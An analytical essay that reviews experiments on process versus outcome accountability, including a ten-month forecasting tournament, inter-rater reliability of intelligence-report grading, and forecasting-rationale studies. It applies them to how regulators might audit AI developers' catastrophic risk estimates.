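Sluga closely replicated the phone experiment, using only the version in which the cues add up. The replication took place at the same university, most of the participants were business students, and one of the original researchers reviewed the materials. The process group again did better, but the difference was about half as large as in the original, and the margin of error included zero. The difference in self-reported analytical thinking also shrank by about half. This single experiment was too small to distinguish a modest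 benefit from none.

Sluga also tried a variation in which two of the four features had no effect on popularity. If process accountability makes people pay attention to useless information, it should have helped less here, but Sluga found no evidence of this. The process group scored slightly better on a final quiz about which features mattered. This is mildly encouraging for auditors, who want people to understand their own methods.

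In the last part of the experiment, participants stopped seeing the right answers. Their predictions, which had been improving, got worse under both kinds of accountability. Some of the phones in this part were new, which may explain the decline. But a developer's analysts face both conditions from the beginning, with no right answers and a new model each time.

During the same part, participants also stated how confident they were in each prediction. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had found better calibration under process accountability, but in Sluga's experiment the process group was no better calibrated than the outcome group. Sluga doesn't count this as a failed replication, because participants were accountable for their predictions about phones and not for their confidence. This difference matters for audits of risk estimates, because a developer would be in a position more like that of Sluga's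 participants if the audit concentrated on the model and data and paid little attention to the stated uncertainty.

### Better than outcome accountability, or better than nothing?

Most of these experiments compare process accountability with outcome accountability. But a developer can't be judged on the outcome of an estimate that is never resolved, so the realistic choice is between auditing its analysis and leaving the estimate unexamined. If the process group did better only because outcome accountability worsened the other group's judgments, an audit might achieve nothing.

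Two experiments with imaginary insects, one in Berlin and one in Basel, compared process accountability with no accountability. In Berlin, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous each insect was from the length of its legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on its back. They made 250 practice estimates and saw the right answer after each. At unpredictable moments, one group also had to justify 20 of these estimates well enough for a stranger to arrive at the same number. People in this group could win a €50 voucher, and their odds improved the closer the stranger came to that number.

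In the Berlin experiment, the features' effects multiplied, so each depended on the others. Justification neither helped nor harmed judgments, although the researchers had expected it to do harm by pushing people to look for simple rules. In Basel, 110 people did a version in which the effects added up. The phone experiment suggests that justification should help in that case, but it didn't. When participants judged new insects at the end without seeing the answers, the data were about 11 times as likely if justification had no benefit as if it had one.

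Justification made people slightly less confident immediately afterwards, but this drop in confidence didn't lead to better estimates. The quality of people's justifications had little or no relation to how well they did.

One limitation is that every participant earned money for accuracy on every estimate, so even those who wrote no justifications had a reason to be careful. A developer whose estimate can never be checked against an outcome has no such reason, so an audit might make more difference there. Writing justifications may also have put participants under little pressure, since their reader was a stranger they would never meet, and an auditor who can ask follow-up questions is harder to satisfy.

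Research that compares accountability with no accountability is more encouraging. Sluga describes experiments in which people knew from the start that they would have to justify themselves to someone whose views they didn't know. Researchers tested whether this would stop auditors and salespeople from distorting new information to fit their first impression, or make people less sensitive to the wording of a choice. Most of these studies suggest that accountability can improve judgment. The benefit may therefore depend on whether people are making a mistake that more careful thought can correct. More careful thought could plausibly correct motivated reasoning about one's own product, but it wouldn't help someone who has no idea how an insect's spots affect its venom.

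### Tasks on which outcome accountability did better

Outcome accountability has also produced better performance in some comparisons. Davis and colleagues (2007) found this in a complex computer simulation of military decisions, although the performance of people who answered for outcomes also declined more over time.

Sluga found a similar advantage in a preliminary experiment about drilling for oil. Participants played geologists who had to choose the most profitable of three sites. They could consult six geological tests, each with a known record of accuracy. For some participants, the best strategy was to weigh all the tests together, while for others it was to use only the most accurate test that favoured one site. They had to learn from their results which strategy was better. The best strategy stayed the same for each participant throughout, so the experiment tested how people learn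 a fixed environment rather than how they adapt to a changing one.

Sluga expected the process group to do better when weighing all the evidence worked best, and the outcome group to do better when ignoring most of it worked best. Overall, the outcome group did better, and its lead grew as the task went on. Even when weighing all the evidence worked best, the outcome group was slightly ahead for part of the task. The process group looked at about as much different information as the other group but went back to it more often, so it seems to have spent its extra effort on rereading.

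This evidence is weak because participants could see only one test result at a time, which made weighing all of them tedious, and the experiment's findings were too uncertain to show whether the advantage depended on the environment. Sluga thought a second, larger experiment was necessary. The outcome group's advantage is also hard to apply to catastrophic risk, because people discovered the better strategy by watching which sites made money.

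Creativity is another possible weak point for process accountability. Part of a risk analyst's job is to imagine failures nobody has thought of before. Häusser and colleagues (2017) asked people for new product ideas, and those who weren't accountable produced more unique ideas than those under either kind of accountability. The groups' ideas were about equally creative on average.

Sluga also ran experiments with matchstick arithmetic problems and word puzzles that depend on remote associations, both of which people tend to solve through sudden insight. The theory was that deliberate reasoning gets in the way of insight, so outcome accountability should produce better results than process accountability. The word puzzle results gave this some preliminary support, but the overall results were mixed. A developer could reasonably let its staff brainstorm scenarios before anyone has to defend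 them, but the evidence isn't strong enough to make this a rule.

### Averaging nine experiments

Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined the results of nine experiments from seven studies. Their measure, the standardised mean difference, is the process group's average performance minus the outcome group's, divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A positive number therefore means that the process group did better.

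Across all nine experiments, the difference was −0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.21 to 0.03), a tiny advantage for outcome accountability that could easily be due to chance. When Sharon and colleagues divided the tasks by complexity, they found a difference of −0.48 on the six complex tasks, in favour of outcome accountability, and 0.96 on the three simple ones, in favour of process accountability. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the outcome group did better than about 68% of the process group on complex tasks, while the average person in the process group did better than about 83% of the outcome group on simple tasks.

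Sharon and colleagues suggest that process accountability takes mental effort. On a simple task, people have effort to spare, so they study the information more carefully. On a complex task, they are already near their limit, and having to attend to their method as well may overwhelm them. Catastrophic risk analysis is complex, so auditing the process might make the analysis worse. But the review included only studies of individual accountability, and all nine experiments were done under laboratory conditions. A developer can give the work to a team and have some people write the documentation while others do the analysis.

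The averages are also much less certain than they look. Heterogeneity is the extent to which experiments disagree by more than chance would explain. Sharon and colleagues measured it with a statistic called Q, which should be about 8 for nine experiments that all measure the same effect. It was 180. From this they calculated I², the share of the variation that chance does not explain:

I² = (180 − 8) / 180 = 96%.

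An I² above 75% counts as high. Based on the published figures, splitting the tasks by complexity appears to account for somewhat more than half of the disagreement between experiments. But I² was still 92% among the complex tasks and 84% among the simple ones, so the experiments within each group disagreed by far more than chance would explain.

Their confidence intervals don't seem to allow for this disagreement. The published average of −0.09 is the same as the result of weighting the two subgroup results by their precision, as if every experiment measured the same effect. By a rough calculation, a common method that allows for real differences between experiments would put a margin of nearly 0.6 on either side of the result for complex tasks, so the true average for such tasks could well be zero.

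There are also mistakes in the published table of experiments. The sample sizes and complexity scores are as follows.

| Task | Outcome group | Process group | Complexity (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament | 207 | 215 | 3 |
| Predicting job performance, abstract thinking | 39 | 40 | 2 |
| Predicting job performance, orderly processes | 39 | 40 | 1 |
| Judging job interviews | 80 | 0 | 1 |
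| Generating product ideas | 37 | 36 | 0 |
| Negotiating a sales contract | 15 | 15 | 2 |
| Predicting the popularity of phones | 43 | 44 | 3 |
| Military simulation, first time | 44 | 46 | 3 |
| Military simulation, second time | 207 | 215 | 2 |

Sharon and colleagues report 1,080 participants in total, but these figures add up to 1,362. The interview study has nobody in its process group, which can't be right for a study comparing process and outcome accountability. The second round of the military simulation has the same numbers as the forecasting tournament, which looks like a copying error. If the second round had the same 90 people as the first, the total would be 1,030, and a process group of 50 in the interview study would bring it to 1,080.

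The error is probably confined to the table. For two groups of similar size, the width of a confidence interval roughly indicates how many people it is based on. The interval for complex tasks runs from −0.62 to −0.33, which suggests about 730 people. The repeated figures would give 1,130 participants for complex tasks. Using 90 people for the second simulation would give 798, which is much closer to that estimate. Still, if the same 90 people took part in both rounds, the analysis counts them twice and treats them as independent evidence.

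The complexity scores are harder to defend. The two doctoral candidates in nursing who rated the tasks agreed closely, but they gave predicting a phone's popularity from four features the same top score as forecasting world events, and gave inventing new products the lowest possible score. A single point put the two job-performance tasks on opposite sides of the line between simple and complex. Only three tasks counted as simple, so reclassifying one could change the result a good deal. The phone experiment also goes against the general finding, since its task counts as complex but the experiment is known for favouring process accountability.

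The choice of studies also matters. Sharon and colleagues had to leave out Siegel-Jacobs and Yates because the published data were incomplete and they could not reach the authors. The nine studies also don't include Simonson and Staw, the failed replication by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, or the investment experiment by Dalla Via and colleagues. The investment experiment would have counted in favour of process accountability, quite possibly on a complex task.

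By contrast, the finding that outcome accountability is better on complex tasks depends heavily on the forecasting tournament, the ten-month experiment by Chang and colleagues. With the corrected figures, the tournament supplies 422 of the 798 participants in the complex group, and larger experiments get more weight in the average.

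## A ten-month forecasting experiment that compared the two

Of these experiments, the forecasting tournament comes closest to the work of a developer's risk analysts. Over ten months, Chang and colleagues repeatedly asked people for the probabilities of world events whose outcomes nobody could yet know. In most earlier experiments, the experimenters knew the right answers from the start.

### Three groups of forecasters

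The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, sponsored the tournament. The experiment ran during the tournament's fourth year, from August 2014 to June 2015, with 1,850 forecasters. Most were well-educated American men, and 39% had taken part the year before. They could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before 2015 or whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. For each question they answered, they gave a probability and could add a written justification. They could change their forecast until the question resolved.

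Everyone first took a 90-minute online course on good forecasting practice, called CHAMPS KNOW after the initials of its ten lessons. Six lessons covered general reasoning. The C, for example, stands for comparison classes, the advice to check how often similar events have happened. The other four covered politics, such as the rules and customs of important institutions.

The researchers then randomly assigned the forecasters to an outcome, process or hybrid group. They told the outcome group that only accuracy counted, however people achieved it. They told the process group that its scores would depend on how well people reasoned, and that bad luck on a question couldn't hurt anyone's score. The hybrid group's scores depended equally on accuracy and process. About a third of each group worked alone, and the rest worked in teams of about 13.

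Members of the outcome group received a Brier score whenever one of their questions resolved, about three times a month, and could see how they ranked. Members of the process group received a process score only once a month, and the hybrid group received both kinds of feedback. All three groups learned how their questions had turned out.

### Building a grade for forecasting

The process score ran from 0 to 100, and half of it measured behaviour. The researchers searched the data from the tournament's first three years for habits that went with accuracy, using LASSO, a statistical method that discards variables that add little to a prediction. They found four: how many forecasts someone made per question, how many links they put in their justifications, how often they clicked on news stories on the platform, and how many "key comments" they wrote (justifications that forecasters themselves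 had marked as particularly useful). Each habit had the same weight, and scores for this half ran from 0 for the worst forecaster to 50 for the best.

Anyone who knew this formula could have raised their score by clicking on more news stories. The researchers explained the general method to forecasters but kept the exact habits and the formula secret. A regulator would struggle to keep them secret.

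For the other half, trained forecasters from outside the experiment read the key comments without seeing the writer's name or probability. They rated each comment from 1 to 5 for how much it helped their own forecast and how insightfully the writer had applied the training. Comments had almost 11 readers on average. To correct for harsh and lenient readers, the researchers compared each rating with the other ratings of the same comment.

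These ratings were new, so the researchers told the process group in a letter (reproduced in the article's appendix) that they would have to check the ratings' reliability and validity before sharing them. For the first three months, forecasters received examples of good comments instead.

The letter also mistakenly tells members of the process group that the researchers will judge them on the accuracy of their forecasts, before describing the process score in detail. The statement about accuracy may have been copied from another group's letter. If the process group received the letter in this form, some members may have believed that accuracy counted too, which would have made the two groups more alike.

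### Accuracy

The researchers compared the groups by averaging each group's forecasts every day and scoring the averages on 135 of the questions. The table shows the main results and the share of forecasters who stayed in the experiment.

| | Outcome | Hybrid | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score of the averaged forecasts (lower is better) | 0.277 | 0.297 | 0.330 |
| Readings of a comment that led the reader to change a forecast | 8.2% | 9.9% | 10.6% |
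| Forecasters who stayed | 85% | 81% | 80% |

On yes-or-no questions, someone who always gave a 63% chance to whatever ended up happening would score about the same as the outcome group. For the process group, the equivalent is 59%. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.5. The gap is therefore modest, but very unlikely to be due to chance. The hybrid group was also clearly more accurate than the process group.

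Individual members of the process group scored 0.018 worse on average than individual members of the outcome group. This difference was about a third of the gap between the groups' averaged forecasts and was only just statistically significant. Chang and colleagues found no significant difference between individuals in the hybrid and outcome groups.

Conformity may explain why the gap grew when the researchers averaged the forecasts. Under the Brier score, a group's average forecast scores better than its average member, by an amount that depends only on how much the members disagree. If the outcome group gained more from averaging, its members probably disagreed more. People who follow the same guidelines may make the same mistakes, and averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone makes. This explanation is only a guess, because the researchers didn't test it and the gaps with and without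 averaging come from different calculations. If it is right, a regulator should be careful about treating similar estimates from several developers as evidence of accuracy when they all follow one audit standard.

The researchers expected the process group to do better at first, because guidelines protect beginners from common errors, and then to fall behind as the outcome group learned by trial and error. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on the earliest questions, but the process group did fall behind as expected, by about 0.04 at the end of the season.

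The gap between the averaged forecasts also widened, mostly while each question was open. The statistics for this look too certain because they seem to treat each day's score as new evidence, although a group's average forecast usually changes little from one day to the next. The gap widened more when the researchers measured the plain distance between forecasts and results, but that measure isn't a proper scoring rule. It rewards exaggeration, so the outcome group may have gained partly by making bolder forecasts.

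Dropouts could also have affected the comparison. About 20% of the process group left, compared with 15% of the outcome group. The process group's results would look better than they should if the least committed people left, and worse if good forecasters left because they disliked the system.

Working in a team didn't noticeably change the effect of accountability. This is weak evidence against the idea that a developer could avoid the drawbacks of process accountability by dividing the analysis and documentation among several people, although the forecasting teams may not have divided their work that way.

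### Better grades without better forecasts

When forecasters submitted a prediction, they could tick which of the ten practices they had used. The process group reported using more practices and wrote longer comments, so ignoring the guidelines doesn't explain why it did worse. In all three groups, people who reported using more practices were more accurate, and by similar amounts.

These two facts are compatible with the process group's poor result because the benefit associated with each practice was small. Using one more practice per forecast was associated with an improvement of about 0.04, on a scale where 1 is the typical spread of scores on a question. Among people who reported using the same number of practices, the process group was still about 0.10 behind the outcome group. A member of the process group would have needed to use about two and a half more practices per forecast to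 close that gap, but the average forecaster used only 1.6.

The link may not be causal either, because careful people may both tick more boxes and make better forecasts. If so, rewarding other people for ticking boxes won't make them careful.

The readers' ratings followed the same pattern. Across the experiment, people whose comments earned higher ratings tended to be more accurate. The correlation between usefulness and Brier score was −0.27, so the ratings accounted for about 7% of the variation in accuracy. The process group's comments were rated 0.17 of a point higher than the outcome group's on the five-point scale, yet its forecasts were less accurate. Most of this advantage in ratings disappeared once the researchers controlled for comment length and the number of practices the writers reported. Readers could see a comment's length but not which practices its writer had ticked.

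This result should worry regulators. Individuals with better grades tended to make more accurate forecasts, but when the researchers compared groups with different incentives, the group with the best grades made the worst forecasts. The other groups were accountable for their accuracy, so people who expect a grade may still forecast better than people who expect no evaluation at all.

### More persuasive comments

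The process group was better at explaining its reasoning to others. Readers who changed their forecast after reading a comment could credit the comment, and the researchers could later check whether the change had made the forecast more accurate.

The researchers illustrate this with a question about whether anyone would officially announce a no-fly zone over Syria. One forecaster thought the chance was 15% and listed military, economic and political obstacles, including the cost of about $1 billion a month. A reader who had put the chance at 30% rated the comment 4 out of 5 and lowered her forecast to 15%. Nobody announced a no-fly zone, so the change improved her daily Brier score from 0.18 to 0.045.

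Comments from the process group were about 29% more likely than those from the outcome group to change a reader's forecast (10.6% of the time compared with 8.2%). Changes that readers credited to a comment improved their accuracy 85% of the time, although some readers might have moved in the right direction anyway as more news came in. The average improvement per change was similar for all three groups.

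Comments from the process group therefore helped more readers, an advantage for an organisation that wants people to learn from each other. Someone who expects a stranger to judge their reasoning has to write down things they would otherwise keep in their head. An audit could have the same benefit if it led a developer to write an analysis that a regulator or another developer could learn from.

But a persuasive comment is little evidence that its writer is accurate, since the process group was the most persuasive and the least accurate. In the tournament, anyone misled by a good explanation would eventually find out. If a developer's report misleads a regulator into lowering its estimate of catastrophic risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 32,000, the regulator probably won't find out.

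Two of the researchers who ran the experiment, Atanasov and Tetlock, later worked on this problem with Karger. In their 2022 proposal for forecasting existential risk, Karger and colleagues suggest running tournaments in which teams try to persuade each other, then checking whether the persuasion improved anyone's accuracy. They want to know whether the most convincing explanations ever make forecasts worse. They would trust measures based on people's opinions only if those measures reduce noise or bias in the estimates or help to predict objective results.

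The hybrid group kept most of both advantages. According to the table, it closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between the process and outcome groups, and about 70% of the gap in persuasiveness. The researchers had worried that people would struggle to pursue two goals at once, but found little sign of it. They tested only an equal weighting of the two goals, so a different weighting might work better.

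### Was process accountability better than nothing?

For judging audits, the comparison with unaccountable forecasters should be the most useful part of the experiment. Unfortunately, it is also the weakest.

The researchers ran this comparison on a separate platform, with people who had heard about the tournament through the media and faced fewer entry requirements. The averaged forecasts of those who weren't accountable scored 0.411, much worse than the 0.282 of an outcome group on the same platform. By comparing this gap with the one in the main experiment, Chang and colleagues estimate that outcome accountability improved accuracy about twice as much as process accountability, which would still have a substantial benefit.

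The estimate comes from comparing people who differed in several ways. The researchers describe random assignment on the separate platform in their methods, but they warn in their results that they had not randomly assigned people to the unaccountable group and that the groups were poorly matched. The unaccountable forecasters also had no training, but this probably matters less, because an untrained outcome group in the main experiment scored 0.269, about the same as the trained one. The two trained outcome groups had almost identical scores on the two platforms, which suggests that the platforms didn't make much difference.

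A more serious problem is that the unaccountable group received no feedback on its reasoning or its results. The process group, which scored 0.330, received a monthly grade and also saw how its questions turned out, so nobody can tell how much of its lead came from expecting a review and how much from seeing the results. A regulator would need to know this because a developer would get the review without the results.

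### Where the standard got its authority

The process group's guidelines were good by the usual test of whether they improve accuracy. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that versions of the training improved individual accuracy by 6% to 12% in each of the tournament's four years, compared with randomly chosen forecasters who had no training. The behavioural half of the process score came from three years of data on who had been accurate, and the researchers wanted to validate the readers' ratings before using them. At every stage, they used forecasts that had resolved to decide what counted as good reasoning.

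Their experiment therefore tested a process standard that they had already checked against results. Nobody has a comparable record for estimates of AI catastrophe. An auditor who wants to reward analysts for considering more scenarios or consulting more experts can't check whether analysts who did so in the past came closer to the true probability. The auditor would have to borrow a standard from a field where forecasts can be checked against outcomes, or rely on what experienced people consider good practice.

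Some standards don't need a track record. If a developer says that a scenario requires two safeguards to fail, but gives the scenario a higher probability than the failure of either one, an auditor can reject the analysis without any data. An auditor can use rules like this to find contradictions and bad arithmetic, but not to decide how much weight to give an expert's opinion or whether a list of scenarios is long enough. Those two judgments could move an estimate from 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 1,000.

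A standard with a good track record can go out of date. In the 2016 analysis, people who updated their forecasts more often were more accurate, but the strength of this link fell from 0.08 in the first year to 0.01 in the third and fourth. Forecasters updated more often in the later years, so an extra update may have improved accuracy less by then. The number of forecasts per question was still one of the four habits that earned points in the fourth year. The researchers could see the link weaken because they had new results every year. An auditor working with unresolved estimates could go on rewarding a useless habit indefinitely.

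The same analysis suggests that borrowing a standard may be difficult. Of the ten practices, only the use of comparison classes was significantly linked to better accuracy in the fourth year. Two others, conducting post-mortems and considering other perspectives, were associated with worse accuracy, though people mostly conduct post-mortems after a bad forecast. Chang and colleagues point out that comparison classes helped even with events that sceptics call unique, such as Greece leaving the eurozone. But history offers other examples of debt crises and currency unions. Comparison classes are harder to apply to some of the estimates that most need them, such as the risk of an AI system escaping human control, because the available comparisons are much more distant and two competent analysts could choose ones that give very different answers.

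### Applying the result to unresolved estimates

The outcome group forecast better in this experiment, but that doesn't mean regulators should avoid process accountability when judging the risk of a catastrophe. The outcome group had about thirty rounds of scores over the season, and its lead grew with time, as it would if people were learning from those scores. Without any results, forecasters under outcome accountability could neither learn from their scores nor be rewarded for accuracy. Chang and colleagues leave open whether their findings would hold with fewer opportunities to learn from feedback, and think they apply best to forecasts with horizons of one to two years.

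The experiment doesn't help supporters of audits much either. Its process group used a standard based on past results and saw new results throughout the season, yet it forecast less accurately than people who answered for results. That gives little reason to expect good estimates from an audit that offers neither advantage, although the experiment doesn't show that such an audit would fail, because nobody in it worked under those conditions.

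The form of process accountability also matters. The researchers had one chance to design each system, and they acknowledge that clearer guidelines or more detailed feedback might have helped the process group. Their eleven reviewers gave ratings on a five-point scale and never asked questions. An auditor who can spend a week interviewing a developer's analysts might find errors that those reviewers would miss.

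*Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral thesis that Tetlock supervised, found in a series of studies that accountability in general did not improve judgment on highly unpredictable or politically charged tasks. It sometimes made judgment worse, although certain types of accountability helped in some contexts. This is another reason for caution, because estimating catastrophic risk from AI is a task of both kinds.

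A closer test would still use questions whose answers become known, but the researchers would hide the results from every forecaster until the end. One group would be accountable to reviewers whose standard did not depend on past accuracy, and another would be accountable to no one. The researchers would then score both groups' forecasts against the results.

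## Whether reviewers can recognise reasoning that leads to accurate estimates

In the ten-month tournament, the researchers compared their reviewers' ratings with results and found a modest link between the ratings and accuracy. An auditor of catastrophic risk estimates has no results to compare with, so the auditor has to rely on evidence from other fields about whether reviewers agree with each other (reliability) and whether the work they prefer leads to accurate estimates (validity).

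### How disagreement between reviewers limits prediction

Two auditors who read the same risk analysis might give it 80 and 45 out of 100. Each grade depends partly on what most reviewers would notice about the analysis and partly on the individual reviewer's taste, mood and attention. Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in grades that comes from what most reviewers would notice.

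Accuracy scores also contain noise, because luck affects which forecasts turn out right. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, scored 515 forecasters on two random halves of the questions they had answered. The correlation between the two sets of scores, which measures the reliability of the accuracy scores, was 0.75 (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one).

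Noise in either measure weakens the correlation that researchers can observe between them:

observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of grades × reliability of accuracy scores).

The underlying correlation can't exceed 1, so the observed correlation can't exceed the square root. If a single reviewer's reliability is 0.30, the ceiling is √(0.30 × 0.75) = 0.47, even if the common part of the grades is a perfect guide to accuracy. (The formula assumes that the two kinds of noise are unrelated.)

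Averaging the grades of several independent reviewers raises the ceiling. If one reviewer's reliability is 0.30, what the reviewers' grades have in common accounts for 0.30 of the variation and noise accounts for 0.70. Averaging k grades leaves the common part unchanged but divides the noise by k, so the reliability of the average is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70/k). The reliability is 0.56 with three reviewers and 0.81 with ten. For any single-reviewer reliability r, the formula is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

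Averaging reviewers' grades, like averaging forecasts, cancels out individual quirks but not mistakes the reviewers share, such as any fondness for long reports. If one reviewer's grades had a correlation of only 0.10 with accuracy, the average of ten reviewers' grades would reach 0.16, and the average of infinitely many would reach 0.18.

### How consistently raters apply the intelligence standards

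Intelligence Community Directive 203 set the 2007 standards for American intelligence analysts. Congress had demanded better analytic standards in 2004, after the attacks of September 11 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. A special office checks whether agencies comply, using a rating scale that describes poor, fair, good and excellent work on nearly every standard.

*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether different people would give the same report the same grade on this scale. The 15 raters had experience marking essays, and all had or were working towards a postgraduate degree in the humanities. After two hours of training and practice, each rater graded the same 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems. The researchers left out the standard about consistency with earlier judgments because there were no earlier reports.

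A single rater's reliability was 0.37, which is poor by the usual convention. Reliability rose to 0.61 for three raters together and 0.90 for all 15. If accuracy scores are as reliable as those of Atanasov and colleagues, the ceiling formula limits the correlation between grades and accuracy to 0.52 for one rater and 0.68 for three.

Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters for real reports. They also found that raters hardly agreed on one standard, the use of effective visual information where appropriate. Dropping it raised the reliability of three raters to 0.76, about as much as adding three more raters would have. A regulator could therefore make its ratings much more reliable by testing its audit standard first and removing the items that raters can't grade consistently.

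The standard on accurate judgments shows that accuracy is hard to grade without results. The scale gave no points for an unclear judgment, one for a conditional judgment and two for an unconditional one. Taken literally, this means a developer would earn more for writing "1 in 1,000" than for writing "1 in 1,000 if our monitoring works", although the second is more informative. Raters' marks on this standard were barely related to their marks on the others.

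The raters' complaints are as useful as the statistics. Some felt that the scale rewarded authors for using headings and separating facts from assumptions, even when they did it badly. One remembered a report that scored very well without addressing the question. Another pointed out that a report could get a "fair" for stating a probability with no explanation, but lost marks for a wrong explanation. A developer graded on that scale would have a reason to leave its weakest inputs unexplained.

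Reliability could be higher or lower in real audits than in this experiment. Experienced auditors might be more consistent than postgraduates with two hours of training, but each made-up problem came with all the information needed to solve it, which isn't true of catastrophic risk. The reports also varied a lot, since the people writing them ranged from junior intelligence analysts to people who had answered a Facebook advertisement. A few large AI companies writing for the same auditor would probably produce more similar reports, which are harder to tell apart. If the real differences between analyses had half the variance, and reviewers' scores were just as noisy, a reliability of 0.37 would fall to 0.22.

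### The agencies' untested bet

Marcoci and colleagues didn't test whether the highest-graded reports were right. Eight years earlier, Tetlock and Mellers had pointed out in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011) that intelligence agencies were relying heavily on the theory that analysts who follow approved procedures make more accurate judgments. The agencies judge analysts by how well they follow those procedures. If the theory is right, supervisors' ratings of an analyst's reasoning should predict the analyst's accuracy. The agencies could test this, because they have perhaps the world's largest collection of such ratings.

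The ratings might fail this test even if the procedures are good. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that managers may think more highly of the reasoning of analysts who agree with them. Similarly, an auditor who believes that AI is dangerous could think more highly of an analysis that reaches that conclusion, and several auditors with that belief would confirm each other's grades.

The agencies also need accuracy scores for their side of the comparison. These are hard to calculate when analysts write that something "might" happen, because readers interpret such words very differently. Such forecasts can still be scored if the words are translated into numbers, as *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2018) did for 2,013 of the 3,622 forecasts it examined from intelligence reports. These forecasts were very well calibrated, though somewhat underconfident.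 This doesn't show that the analysts' supervisors could have picked out the best of them by reading their work.

Tetlock and Mellers also describe how reviewers can change estimates without improving them, which they call "accountability ping-pong". Critics blamed the agencies for missing the September 11 attacks, and then for reporting weapons in Iraq that didn't exist. An agency can respond to the first kind of criticism by issuing more warnings and to the second by issuing fewer. This trades missed threats for false alarms, or the reverse, but the agency gets no better at telling real threats from imaginary ones. A developer whose auditor complains about low estimates could likewise double all of them. The auditor might well grade the new analysis higher, but the developer would know no more about which of its models is the most dangerous.

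Reviewers may not improve with practice, either. Tetlock and Mellers cite work by Kahneman and Klein suggesting that experts develop sound intuitions when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn how well they did. An auditor of catastrophic risk estimates could spend a whole career grading analyses without learning whether any of the grades were deserved.

### What accurate forecasters write and do

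Forecasting tournaments make it possible to compare forecasters' reasoning with their accuracy, because the outcomes eventually become known. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used computer programs to grade tens of thousands of written justifications, then checked whether the grades predicted accuracy.

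One program looked for comparison classes in what forecasters wrote. When a tournament asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known such launch had been in 2017, a first step towards working out how often these launches happen. The program learned to recognise reasoning like the second forecaster's from words such as "year", "average" and "last".

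Another program measured two kinds of complexity in reasoning. Elaborative complexity means giving many reasons for one conclusion, often linked by words like "moreover". Dialectical complexity means taking competing views seriously, with more use of words like "however". Dialectical complexity predicted accuracy better, which gives some support for asking a developer to address the best evidence against its own estimate.

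Atanasov and colleagues studied behaviour instead of text, measuring how often people revised their forecasts and by how much. They then tested whether these habits predicted accuracy on a different set of questions. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions.

The table shows how strongly each sign of good forecasting predicted accuracy. The first three rows come from Karvetski and colleagues, who studied two groups of forecasters, and the rest from Atanasov and colleagues. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that, of two randomly chosen forecasters, the one who does better on that sign is also more accurate, where 50% is no better than guessing. The conversion assumes that accuracy and scores on each sign follow bell curves.

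| Sign of a good forecaster | Correlation with accuracy | Chance of picking the more accurate of two |
|---|---|---|
| Says they used comparison classes (tick box) | 0.15 | 55% |
| Takes competing views seriously in writing | 0.20 and 0.28 | 56% and 59% |
| Uses comparison classes in writing | 0.18 and 0.32 | 56% and 60% |
| Revises forecasts often | 0.32 | 60% |
| Makes small revisions | 0.45 | 65% |
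| Was accurate on other questions | 0.75 | 77% |

The quality of someone's reasoning is only weakly related to their accuracy. An auditor who chose between two developers based on their written analyses would do only a little better than chance. The human reviewers in the ten-month experiment fall in the same range, with a correlation of 0.27. These figures overstate how well an auditor would do, because researchers averaged each person's grades over at least ten questions, and usually many more, while an auditor may have only one analysis from each developer.

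The tick box on which forecasters stated that they had used comparison classes was the worst predictor of accuracy. In the year for which Karvetski and colleagues could compare the two, the program's assessment of the text predicted accuracy about twice as well as these statements. An auditor should therefore read the analysis itself rather than rely on a developer's declaration that it followed good practice.

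As in the ten-month experiment, process accountability improved people's grades more than their accuracy. After allowing for length, Karvetski and colleagues found that it increased the use of comparison classes about as much as being a superforecaster did. But process accountability was associated with an accuracy gain of only 0.04, compared with 0.23 for being a superforecaster, on a scale where 1 is the typical spread of scores on a question. The superforecasters' accuracy isn't surprising, because they earned their title by being accurate. Auditors still face a problem, because the same phrase about past events can come from a skilled analyst or from someone following instructions.

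Small revisions raise a similar problem. Atanasov and colleagues found that people who made small revisions were mostly better from the start, so they had less to correct. When the researchers recalculated everyone's forecasts with revisions of different sizes, revisions 20% to 30% larger improved accuracy by 0.3%. Small revisions were therefore a sign of skill, and a rule requiring them would probably not have helped.

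This measure also makes little sense for tiny probabilities. The average revision in the tournament was 20 percentage points. A developer that cut its estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 32,000 would have moved it by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so this 32-fold change would count in the developer's favour as a small revision.

A language model could grade an analysis more thoroughly than a program that counts words, because it can follow the argument. It would also be cheap enough to run many times. But ten grades from one model are likely to agree because the model misses the same problems every time, so their agreement would be no reason to trust them. Researchers would have to check the grades against actual outcomes, as they do with human grades.

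### When careful people still disagree

Judging an estimate by its reasoning works best if good reasoning leads different people to similar estimates. It often does for next month's oil price, but some of the most careful forecasters have reached very different estimates of catastrophic risk.

Specialists and superforecasters hardly changed each other's estimates in the four-month debate that was part of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them with others of the same type. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and everyone debated and forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

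The organisers reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

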